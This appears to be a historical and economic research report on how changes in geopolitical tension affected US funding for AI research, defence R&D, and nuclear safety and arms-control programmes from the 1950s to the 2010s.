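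DARPA's managers were becoming more demanding in any case. In 1969 Roberts gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget, which made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to examine. The biggest change came in 1975, when George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, became DARPA's director. He required every proposal to explain how its sponsors would measure success and what "mid-term exams" the project would face.

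A group of AI researchers came to see Heilmeier and, as he remembered it, told him to get the money to good people and ask no questions. He thought this was irresponsible and said they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He was willing to fund AI, but he wanted uses for it, such as a simulated navy command centre. At the start of the 1970s, the computing office spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research. Under Heilmeier those proportions roughly reversed, while the total stayed flat.

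The Mansfield rule gave managers a reason to demand military uses, and Heilmeier, who had worked at the Pentagon since the early 1970s, shared the thinking behind it. But he arrived at DARPA five years after Congress had relaxed the wording, and he pressed AI researchers harder than Roberts had. By then, his own view of the field probably mattered more than the law.

The speech-understanding programme is the best-known casualty. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of an academy committee chaired by Pierce, and committed $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a computer that could understand any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

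In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but it relied heavily on information about which sentences a speaker might use. Nobody had settled beforehand exactly how to test the systems, and people at DARPA and in the field argued over whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA let the programme end without the second five years that Roberts had planned. When it returned to speech recognition in 1984, it first agreed with the researchers on how to judge the results.

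The dispute over the tests explains the end of DARPA's speech recognition programme better than détente does. The agency began the programme during détente and paid for all five years, which would be odd if détente had made it indifferent to speech recognition.

The depth of the 1970s cuts is unclear. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that people at DARPA wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million contracts to almost nothing. He blamed his colleagues, who promised more in each proposal because they felt they couldn't promise less than in the last one. DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. Yet the National Research Council found that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". The field itself was growing, with membership in the AI group of the main American society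 for computing rising from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978.

DARPA's whole budget fell in real terms from 1970 to 1976, partly because of inflation, and had not regained its 1970 level by 1979. These dates match détente closely, but Roland and Shiman attribute the harsher climate to Vietnam, Watergate and a Congress that had stopped trusting the military and the intelligence agencies. A more threatening Soviet Union might have reduced that distrust, but it had causes other than détente.

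Renewed tension probably doesn't explain the whole recovery either. In 1979 Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, said he would take over DARPA's computing office only if its budget grew. The agency's director agreed, and Kahn started in August, four months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the growth came after the invasion, though, and the office's budget reached $82 million by 1982.

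### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. The ministry set aside about $850 million. Japan was an American ally, and its companies had already taken much of the car and consumer electronics market from American companies.

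Robert Kahn thought microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and wanted more money for them. In September 1982 he proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years, and gave competition with Japan as the reason. The draft of May 1983, two months after Reagan announced his missile defence programme, kept the same three fields of research but replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the external threat.

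DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for general research and insisted on military products. The final plan, of October 1983, promised one for each service:

- The army would get a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour.
- The air force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer that would help a pilot with everything from navigation to tactics.
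- The navy would get a system to help commanders understand a battle and plan their next moves.

The vehicle alone would need an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, with about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second, so the planners were counting on at least a seventyfold increase in speed.

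Congress found the threat from Japan more persuasive. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, had just published a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the danger and recommended giving the agency much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

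Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come home believing that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still argued for the programme by citing the Japanese threat, which he knew was exaggerated. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted later. Congress approved the programme, and Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983.

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, on top of its existing computing budget. This is good evidence that a perceived threat can raise AI spending, even when it comes from a rival that is not an enemy, such as Japan. Other responses to Japan support this. In 1983 the British government began its £350 million Alvey programme, which revived AI research there after a decade of neglect. American firms pooled money in a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology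 Corporation, whose research budget approached $70 million by 1985.

But no one can say how much DARPA would have received if Japan had been the only threat. Cooper asked for the money during a large military build-up against the Soviet Union, and he needed the support of Pentagon officials who cared more about weapons than about Japanese computers.

### Why the money stopped growing

Some experts doubted the programme from the start. In a 1984 review for the Pentagon, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, questioned whether AI was as ready as the plan suggested. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve.

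The federal deficit led to the first large cut. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts. The act and an earlier reduction by Congress lowered the combined budget of DARPA's two computing offices from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July. Reagan had exempted military personnel and missile defence, so the cuts to the rest of the Pentagon's budget had to be larger.

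DARPA's leaders then diverted some of the remaining money. James Tegnalia, who became acting director in 1985 and stayed on as deputy, preferred weapons to computers and moved computing money to projects such as Armor/Anti-armor, a $40 million programme in 1987 meant to improve American armoured forces relative to Soviet ones. In this case the Soviet threat reduced funding for AI, much as the Vietnam War had reduced funding for research.

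These cuts reduced Strategic Computing's funding for new computer designs by almost half. Its AI funding fell less, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, and rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

AI's own troubles began in the autumn of 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked computing power and good ideas, and he likened pursuing it with existing methods to rowing to the moon. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon recalled that after they spent half an hour describing their progress in speech, language and navigation, he told them he saw no new ideas.

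His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He cancelled the driverless vehicle and cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But he raised funding for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests, and he favoured parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. If DARPA had lost interest in technology because the Soviet Union seemed less dangerous, it would have had no reason to favour either. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who became its director in 1989, restored much of the money for basic AI research in the 1991 budget, even though the Soviet threat was receding.

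Federal figures cast doubt on a government-wide winter in 1988. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, by the National Research Council's count. That count seems to include nearly all of the Strategic Computing programme, and therefore a lot of money for chips and parallel computers. Excluding that programme, funding rose from $57 million in 1984 to $165 million in 1987, then slipped to $159 million in 1988. DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by $8 million in 1988, but civilian agencies increased theirs by $8.5 million.

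Private customers were giving up on AI at the same time. In 1987 the market for LISP machines, specialised computers that ran the programming language most American AI researchers used, collapsed within a year after being worth about half a billion dollars. By then, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work for less. Companies also found that expert systems were expensive to update and could make absurd mistakes in unusual cases. These customers had no reason to care about arms control, so their loss of interest is some of the best evidence that AI itself had disappointed people.

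Strategic Computing's budget peaked at $132 million in 1988 and fell below $100 million by 1990, a year before the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, a high-performance computing programme, received far more money but dropped the goal of machine intelligence. Government support for advanced computing therefore grew as the Cold War ended. By then, Roland and Shiman note, Japan seemed a greater danger to American interests than communism did. Competition with Japan had persuaded Congress to fund Strategic Computing, and Japan looked stronger than ever while DARPA was cutting AI.

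### Which cause fits best?

The table sets the main cuts beside the one large increase.

| Episode | Great-power tension | Technical disappointment | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Moderate: a thaw in 1963, then Vietnam | Severe | Support ended after about $20 million |
| British AI, 1973 | Low between the superpowers | Severe in Lighthill's view; researchers disagreed | Work continued at only a few universities |
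| DARPA speech programme, 1976 | Fairly low, but rising | Disputed | $3 million a year ended with no successor |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Very high, plus fear of Japan | Low: many experts were optimistic | About $1 billion added over ten years |
| DARPA computing offices, 1986 | High, but starting to ease | Some doubts | Down 31 percent in six months |
| DARPA AI and robotics, 1987–1989 | Easing quickly | Severe in Schwartz's view | Down from $47 million to under $31 million |

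Someone could still make a good case that easing tension caused the AI winters. AI often disappoints, so disappointment alone can't explain why funders made cuts when they did. The government paid for machine translation for twelve years despite poor results, and DARPA asked little of its AI laboratories through most of the 1960s. A frightened funder may tolerate missed promises because it worries that a rival will succeed first. On this view, each thaw made funders less patient. Heilmeier arrived at DARPA during détente, and Schwartz made his cuts as Reagan and Gorbachev were signing their missile treaty.

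This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Roughly half of the years from 1957 to 1991 fall within a thaw of some kind, so a cut at a random date would have about an even chance of falling in one. Four of the five cuts in the table did, counting 1986. If the cuts were independent, at least four would fall in a thaw by luck almost one time in five. Several involved the same agency, so they may not have been independent, which would make a chance result like this more likely.

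The people who made the cuts also left a fairly clear record of their reasons. Pierce, Lighthill and Schwartz all criticized the technology's limited abilities, and none argued that the Soviet Union had become less dangerous. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but these men had little to gain by hiding that one, because a thaw would have been a respectable argument for saving money.

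Technical disappointment is the best explanation for the cuts of 1966, 1973 and 1987, and probably for the end of the speech programme. The budget deficit explains the 1986 cut. Distrust of the military and impatience with AI both contributed to DARPA's turn to applied work in the 1970s, and détente could have contributed too. A rise in threat clearly increased spending on AI capability in 1983, but there is little sign that a fall in threat reduced it. A thaw between the United States and China would put AI budgets at greater risk if it came when AI was also failing to deliver.

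The AI winters offer no evidence of how easing tension affects AI safety spending, because none of these funders had a separate AI safety budget to cut. Some computer scientists were concerned about safety, however. In 1981 a group at a Xerox laboratory in California started an electronic discussion group about computers and nuclear war, which became a nonprofit, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, in 1983. Its members warned that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons, and they opposed using Strategic Computing to build autonomous weapons. The tension that helped DARPA get its billion dollars also alarmed these critics, but they had to make their case from outside the programme.

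## Across many countries, does spending follow threat?

Countries that face a greater danger of war spend more on their militaries, and government money for defence research leads firms to spend more of their own. Economists and political scientists have estimated both effects from decades of data on many countries, so the results depend less on a few officials' opinions than the history of Sputnik or DARPA does. But the data do not isolate AI spending, and the link between a military budget and a company's AI research has several steps, most of them uncertain.

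### Threat and military budgets

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated how likely each pair of countries was to have a fatal dispute, meaning a military clash in which someone dies. They did not simply count wars, because a country may arm against an attack that never comes. Their model draws on liberal theories of international relations, which predict that democracies and trading partners fight less, and on realist theories, which emphasize power and alliances.

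They then combined the probabilities for each country's pairs to get its yearly probability of a fatal dispute with any other country. Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of a fatal dispute with one neighbour and a 3 percent chance with another, and the two risks are independent. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95.1 percent, so the threat it faces is about 4.9 percent.

The last step was to compare this threat with military spending, allowing for the size of the economy, arms races, the spending of friendly countries, democracy, civil war and actual fighting. When the probability of a fatal dispute was one percentage point higher, military spending was 3 percent higher. In a 2009 draft of the study, this estimate of threat influenced spending more than any of several factors that governments could learn about only afterwards.

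If a thaw lowered a country's probability from 10 to 5 percent, the result would imply a cut of about 14 percent in its military spending (1 − 1/1.03⁵).

Few countries face enough danger for it to fall by five points. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years. Only 3 percent of its observations, each for one country in one year, include a conflict between states that killed at least 25 people in battle. Smaller fatal clashes are more common, but a five-point fall would still be large. A 14 percent cut would also be hard to attribute to a thaw, because the average military budget in the data rose or fell by 12 percent from one year to the next.

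The model estimates danger from the circumstances of each pair of countries, whereas budgets depend on what decision-makers believe. One advantage is that an agency can't change the estimate by exaggerating a threat to get money. But the model would also have missed Washington's fear of a "missile gap" in the 1950s. Similarly, a friendly summit could change many minds about China without changing trade, alliances or the modelled probability.

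The United States and China may also respond differently to the same threat. Von Hagen Jamar (2017) studied the long nineteenth century, which historians usually end in 1914, and found that democracies armed in proportion to foreign threats while autocracies responded less. If that still holds, easing tension would reduce military spending less in China than in the United States. Those earlier states were very different from modern China, so the finding is only a reason not to assume that the same estimate fits both countries.

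A bigger problem is that military budgets mostly pay for things other than research, such as salaries, fuel and equipment. European Union members spent €17 billion on defence R&D in 2025, or 4.0 percent of their defence spending, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). A government could cut its military budget by 14 percent without cutting research, or double its research spending and raise the total by only 4 percent. American defence research fell less than half as far as weapons purchases after 1987, so research may well respond less to threat than military budgets do.

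### What firms do when a supplier looks risky

A foreign threat can also change private research even when government budgets stay the same. *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether firms invent more when the countries that supply their industry become politically unstable.

They took political risk ratings from the International Country Risk Guide, which scores 147 countries on twelve components, including corruption, armed conflict and the military's role in politics. For each American industry, they multiplied each supplier country's risk by the square of its share of the industry's imports and summed the results. Squaring gives extra weight to dependence on a single supplier. If an industry buys 80 percent of its imports from one country and 20 percent from another, the weights are 0.64 and 0.04, so risk in the larger supplier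 counts sixteen times as much as risk in the smaller one. Without squaring, it would count four times as much.

When an industry's exposure rose by one standard deviation, its American patenting rose by about 22 percent. For minerals, where geology determines which countries are suppliers, the increase was about 27 percent. R&D spending by listed companies also rose. Patenting did not start to rise before the risk did, which makes it less likely that the invention came first. Political risk in the countries that buy an industry's exports had no effect, as one would expect if firms were worried about supplies.

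Flynn and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a firm can either import a part or make its own version. Unless the danger becomes severe, the least productive firms keep importing because their own version would cost too much. The most productive firms never needed the import. Firms in between invest in improving their own version in case a political crisis makes the imported one expensive or unavailable. The data fit this fairly well. The response was strongest among firms between the 75th and 90th percentiles of earlier patenting, and close to zero in the bottom quarter.

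Government money does not seem to explain much of the increase. Private firms held most of the additional patents, and patents from government-funded research responded less than others.

In a larger sample of countries, risk in non-allied suppliers raised patenting, while risk in allied suppliers had no clear effect. The most likely reason is that political trouble more often leads to trade barriers between countries that are not allies. An increase in risk made a new trade restriction nearly 15 percentage points more likely in a non-allied pair than in an allied one. The gap between allies and non-allies came mainly from changes in how a country is governed, such as more military involvement in politics. Wars produced no significant gap, presumably because they disrupt supplies to both groups.

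Advanced chips fit this mechanism well. A Chinese AI company that depends on American chips could lose them if Washington stops the sales, so it has reason to support a Chinese supplier or find ways to use fewer chips. Flynn and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese firms raised their R&D after the United States restricted exports in 2007. They also suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed reasoning models that need much less computing power partly because of the risk to chip imports. This is plausible, but they did not test it. American companies have a similar worry about chips from Taiwan, which China claims.

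A thaw would weaken the reason to develop substitutes, but firms would still have the ones they had already developed. In the model, imports from a risky country fall even if the feared disruption never happens. In the trade data, countries that became riskier lost more exports in industries that sold to highly innovative markets, and this extra loss showed no sign of shrinking over several years. A thaw might therefore reduce research spending on chips without returning the chip trade to its old pattern.

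The 22 percent figure may be too high. A 10 percent rise in exposure went with about 3 percent more patents in the American data but less than 1 percent more in the worldwide data. The worldwide comparison is stricter because it removes the effect of anything that changes an industry everywhere, such as a global boom in chip research. The worldwide estimate was about the same for the quarter of markets with the most patents, so countries that do little research don't explain the difference.

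Flynn and colleagues also compare industries with one another within the same year, so their results show where inventive effort goes but not whether the total grows. If chip companies respond to a threat by hiring engineers from other industries, chip patents will rise while total research stays the same.

Political risk inside a supplier country also differs from rivalry with it. China's risk rating could worsen during a thaw with Washington if its own politics became less stable. The finding about non-allies is more relevant to rivalry, but it still concerns how firms react to turmoil in an unfriendly country rather than to a change in how unfriendly that country is.

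### How defence research affects private research

Public research money could reduce or increase private research. A defence laboratory might hire engineers whom companies wanted and push up engineers' wages. Or it might make discoveries that companies can build on, and pay for equipment and training that companies would not have bought themselves.

A simple comparison can't settle which effect is larger, because governments choose which industries to support. If they favour industries that are already growing, public and private research will rise together even when neither affects the other. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) addresses this problem by using changes in each industry's predicted defence research funding. Military and political considerations largely determine defence budgets, so these changes should have little to do with an industry's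 commercial prospects. The data cover industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France.

They found that a 10 percent increase in government-financed R&D led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded R&D. In the first version of the paper, from 2019, their estimate was 4.3 percent. The additional private research also made industries more productive. When one government paid for more research in an industry, firms in the same industry in other countries also did more research. If the United States cut its R&D funding as tensions eased, private research abroad could therefore fall too. But most OECD countries are friendly to one another, so the effect on a rival might differ.

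These percentages do not transfer easily to an industry where the government funds very little of the R&D. If the government spends $20 billion on R&D and firms spend $80 billion, a 10 percent increase in public money costs $2 billion and, at the lower estimate, brings in $4 billion from firms, or $2 for every public dollar. If the government spends $1 billion and firms spend $99 billion, the same percentages imply that $0.1 billion of public money brings in almost $5 billion, or nearly $50 for every public dollar, which is hard to believe. AI is closer to the second case, so a change in government research money would probably have a smaller effect there than the estimate implies.

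Calò, Kramer and Tomasone (2025), in *The Impact of Public Defence R&D Spending on Private R&D Spending*, also found crowding in, but with a long delay. They studied 12 European Union countries and a wider group of 17 countries over about four decades, and estimated how much private R&D had changed in each of the ten years after an increase in public defence R&D. Private R&D showed no statistically significant change in the first few years, then grew and peaked around the ninth year. The increase in patents became significant after three years.

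In the European countries, a one-off increase in defence research led to almost €2 of additional private research for each extra public euro over the whole period. This is close to what Moretti and colleagues' estimate implies for an industry where the government pays for a fifth of R&D. The evidence was weaker in the wider group, where the effect passed only a loose test of statistical significance, and only from the fifth to the ninth year. It was stronger in countries that were already good at innovation.

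The sample includes neither the United States nor China. An increase of 1 percent of GDP is far larger than the sampled countries' defence research budgets, so the result extrapolates well beyond their experience. Calò and colleagues also assumed that private research doesn't influence defence research budgets, which is a weaker safeguard than the one Moretti and colleagues used. The long delay is still plausible, because discoveries usually come before the products that use them. If a thaw lasted only three or four years, tension could return before private research had responded.

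### Following a thaw from budget to laboratory

Multiplying the estimates together gives a rough idea of how much a thaw would reduce private research. The table assumes the five-point fall in threat from the earlier example. It also assumes that defence research shrinks in proportion to the military budget, and that defence makes up about half of government R&D, as it does in the United States.

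| Step | Size of the response | Change after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to military spending | 3 percent per percentage point (Nordhaus and colleagues) | −14 percent |
| Military spending to defence R&D | Assumed to be proportional | −14 percent |
| Defence R&D to all government R&D | Defence is about half of the total | −7 percent |
| Government R&D to private R&D | 5 to 6 percent per 10 percent (Moretti and colleagues) | −3 to −4 percent |

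On these assumptions, even a large thaw would lower private research by only 3 or 4 percent, and perhaps not for several years. AI is growing so quickly that a drop of this size would probably go unnoticed. The calculation leaves out the direct effect of risk on firms, which Flynn and colleagues measured and which could matter more for chips.

The 3 percent estimate in the first step would be too large if military spending provoked conflict, because part of the link between threat and spending would then reflect spending's effect on threat. Benmelech and Monteiro found little sign of this. An increase in military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run, and a 12 percent increase went with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Autocracies were an exception, with a slightly higher risk. Provocation therefore probably doesn't account for much of the estimate.

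A more serious problem is that each of these estimates uses one number for both increases and decreases, so they assume that a equals b in the earlier equation. But US federal R&D fell much more slowly than it had risen. If budgets respond half as strongly to a fall in threat as to a rise, the final figure in the table drops to about 2 percent. Military budgets do eventually fall. World military spending declined from the early 1990s to 2001 in Benmelech and Monteiro's data, but the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by then, whereas in a thaw the rival still exists.

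Public research funding can increase private research, but cutting it may not simply have the opposite effect. The Pentagon's cuts to university funding led scientists to move into industry, so a cut could help private research for a few years before hurting it.

The data are also old. Nordhaus and colleagues' sample ends in 2000, and Calò and colleagues mostly studied years before companies began spending heavily on large AI models. Much of that spending goes on data centres and chips, which count as capital expenditure rather than R&D, so even a correct estimate for private R&D would not cover it.

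Firms may now pay more attention to rivalry than they did in those samples. Chatterji and Murray (2025), in *How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation*, point out that economists did most of their research on innovation during decades of fairly stable relations between the great powers. Governments now try to control important technologies, including advanced chips, from the first idea to large-scale production. A chip company choosing a factory site has to consider export controls and subsidies that hardly mattered to it in 1995. If a thaw led governments to relax those policies, the company's investment could rise or fall by much more than 3 or 4 percent.

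## What happened to nuclear safety and arms-control spending when tension changed?

During the Cold War the US government paid for nuclear weapons and, separately, for work to stop them from causing a disaster. Four safety and arms-control programmes grew for different reasons, and their funding did not simply rise and fall with tension. Only the Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured Soviet weapons, depended on a thaw. All four cost very little compared with the arsenal.

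The United States spent an average of $98 billion a year on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, according to Schwartz's *The Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. About 14 percent of the programme's cost went on command, control, communications and intelligence, which had to ensure that weapons would fire on a valid order and would not fire without one. Nobody can neatly divide that cost between the two purposes, but part of it was safety spending, so the real safety share was larger than that of the four programmes alone.

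### Detecting Soviet tests

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Each had to rely on the others' word that they had stopped. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of an American weapons laboratory, describes verification as a major obstacle in the talks on a permanent ban. An expert panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner reported on the problem in 1959. That September the Defense Department began Project Vela and gave ARPA the money to run it.

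Vela's satellites monitored the atmosphere and space for explosions, while its seismologists worked on detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different patterns of waves. Those patterns were hard to distinguish when the signal was weak and recorded thousands of miles away.

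In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a large expansion of Vela, the research on detecting underground nuclear tests, to support the test-ban talks. Annual spending on it rose from $10 million to a rate of about $66 million. In the same month the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. The talks were the reason for Vela, but the United States needed the seismometers because it did not trust Moscow.

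Vela's seismology work cost $202 million before 1970, not including the satellites, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Spread over the decade and adjusted for inflation, that was about 0.1 percent of average spending on nuclear weapons.

ARPA's seismic research budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a drop of about 86 percent after inflation. The drop coincided with détente, but the end of an ARPA-funded programme to build large arrays of seismometers may explain more of it. Universities kept receiving about $6 million a year throughout the decade, so nearly all of the nominal cut fell on other work.

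The budget more than doubled as relations worsened, reaching $18 million in 1982. By then, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing bombs larger than a 1974 treaty allowed. That suspicion probably made it easier to justify research on measuring explosions from abroad.

In September 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. Funding for outside research on monitoring fell from about $12 million a year to $8.8 million in fiscal year 1997, even though researchers now had to study underwater sound and radioactive particles as well as seismic waves. With the treaty signed, the government wanted working detectors more than new science. It was spending much more on equipment, including $45.1 million for satellite systems and $20.3 million for a centre to process monitoring data.

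### Locks on American warheads

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with the forces of several European allies. American custodians were supposed to control them, but members of Congress who inspected the bases late that year found that this control was often only token. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that the inspecting members had feared sabotage, unstable allied governments and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could open.

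Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes for such a lock in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). In order of increasing difficulty, they were:

- to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
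- to make a stolen weapon useless.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already achieved part of the first aim and that the last would need a weapon that could destroy itself if someone tampered with the lock. For the time being, bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. Some bombs that were hard to convert would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

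He gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The most expensive, at $23.4 million, covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. Kennedy chose it on 6 June 1962. It cost about a tenth of 1 percent of what the United States spent on nuclear weapons in an average year.

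The Soviet threat gave the military a reason to resist coded locks on nuclear weapons. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had hurried into service. If a Soviet attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops might be unable to fire their weapons. The committee supported locks on weapons in allied hands but saw no need for them on American ships. The administration pressed on, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks the government's highest priority.

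Kennedy ordered the locks after the Berlin Wall went up and before the Cuban missile crisis, so they did not depend on easing tension. They also did not slow deployment. In May 1962, officials had told Congress that the president would resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). The locks may have made that decision easier to defend.

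### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The US created its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) at a time of high tension because it hoped to negotiate. Kennedy signed the law on 26 September 1961, six weeks after construction of the Berlin Wall began. He had asked John McCloy, formerly the top American official in occupied Germany, to restart disarmament talks with Moscow and set up a permanent agency, according to ADST's *Stopping the Madness through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories.

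Its budget reached about $10 million in fiscal year 1966, or roughly 0.05 percent of average inflation-adjusted spending on nuclear weapons. According to Congress's auditor, 58 percent of that budget, nearly $6 million, went to research by outside experts (GAO 1984). By 1975, spending on that research had fallen to about $1 million.

Between those years the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and their first agreements limiting their own arsenals. Arms-control research therefore shrank as agreements accumulated, even though negotiators had not answered every question. Krepon writes in *ACDA* that the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons had loopholes whose consequences took another decade to control.

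Domestic politics was at least as important. Nixon distrusted the agency, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, negotiated without its knowledge. After the 1972 election the agency lost a fifth of its employees, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches*. Staff figures in GAO's *Information on ACDA's Personnel and Budget Levels and Related Matters* (1983) imply a slightly smaller net loss, from 168 permanent employees at the end of fiscal year 1972 to 141 a year later.

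Research was also the easiest spending to cut. The agency's director told Congress in 1978 that he had used research money to pay staff, and managers did the same in the early 1980s to avoid layoffs. A small agency that is struggling to pay its staff will usually postpone research that might help future negotiators.

Funding recovered in the later 1970s, while the two sides were negotiating again. Authorised permanent staff had reached 199 in 1979, and outside research was back to $3.8 million in 1980. Then relations collapsed, and outside research fell to $1.15 million in 1983, while ARPA's seismic research budget rose by 64 percent between 1980 and 1983. Both budgets paid for work on arms control, but seismology could also help detect Soviet cheating, so it was still useful to officials who expected no new treaty.

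The agency was short of money only briefly, despite high tension. In 1983 members of Congress from both parties complained that it could not do its job, and Reagan asked for more money in August. Congress authorised $20.9 million for fiscal year 1984, about $4.5 million more than the administration had first requested.

The end of the Cold War brought new treaties to negotiate and carry out, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's budget grew to $61.2 million in the 1990s, roughly twice its 1981 level after inflation. The extra money didn't restore the agency's research, which had "declined markedly since the 1960s and 1970s", according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992). The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued that too little remained to negotiate, since the Soviet Union was gone and so many treaties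 had been signed. The government closed the agency in 1999 and moved its work to the State Department.

### Securing Soviet weapons

The Nunn-Lugar programme began because the Soviet Union was collapsing. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar warned that someone might steal, sell or use Soviet nuclear weapons. That November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $400 million helping to transport, guard and destroy them. Opponents called this foreign aid and argued that it would free Moscow to spend its own money on new weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* recounts.

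The work needed Russian consent at almost every step. American officials had to negotiate legal agreements before they could spend anything in the former Soviet states, and they spent little in the first year. The Pentagon later bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead storage sites, but Russia insisted on putting it up itself and reportedly made little progress. The Pentagon also bought alarms and other equipment that it could not install because the Russian military would not let Americans inside the sites. Agreements in February 2003 gave Americans some access.

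Between fiscal years 1992 and 2012, Congress authorised $300 million to $523 million a year for the Pentagon's part of the programme. Including the Energy and State departments' parts, the total passed $13 billion. The lowest year was 1996, when a new Republican majority in the House questioned the programme. George W. Bush's first budget cut the Pentagon's part by nearly 10 percent. The Russian arms-control expert Dvorkin (2015) recalls Republicans arguing that Moscow was modernising its arsenal and could afford to dismantle old weapons itself.

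American funding followed relations with Moscow only loosely. It rose after the Kosovo war of 1999 and again, slightly, after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. By then supporters were mainly warning about terrorists, who could exploit a badly guarded warehouse whether or not the two governments were friendly.

The end of the Cold War also reduced weapons spending. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998) estimates that by 1998 the United States was spending about $35 billion a year on nuclear forces and related work such as cleaning up waste, $22 billion less than in 1990. The Pentagon's part of Nunn-Lugar received $382 million in fiscal year 1998, less than 2 percent of that reduction. However, threat reduction's share of nuclear spending kept growing. In fiscal year 2008, threat reduction of all kinds, inside and outside Russia, made up 9.9 percent of a $52.4 billion nuclear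 budget (Schwartz and Choubey 2009).

Cooperation in Russia ended in stages. In June 2013 the American and Russian governments replaced the main agreement with a narrower one that dropped all work with Russia's defence ministry. Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and that December it told American officials that it was ending most of their joint work with Rosatom, its state nuclear company, according to Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told The World (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer defend the idea that a weak Russia needed American help.

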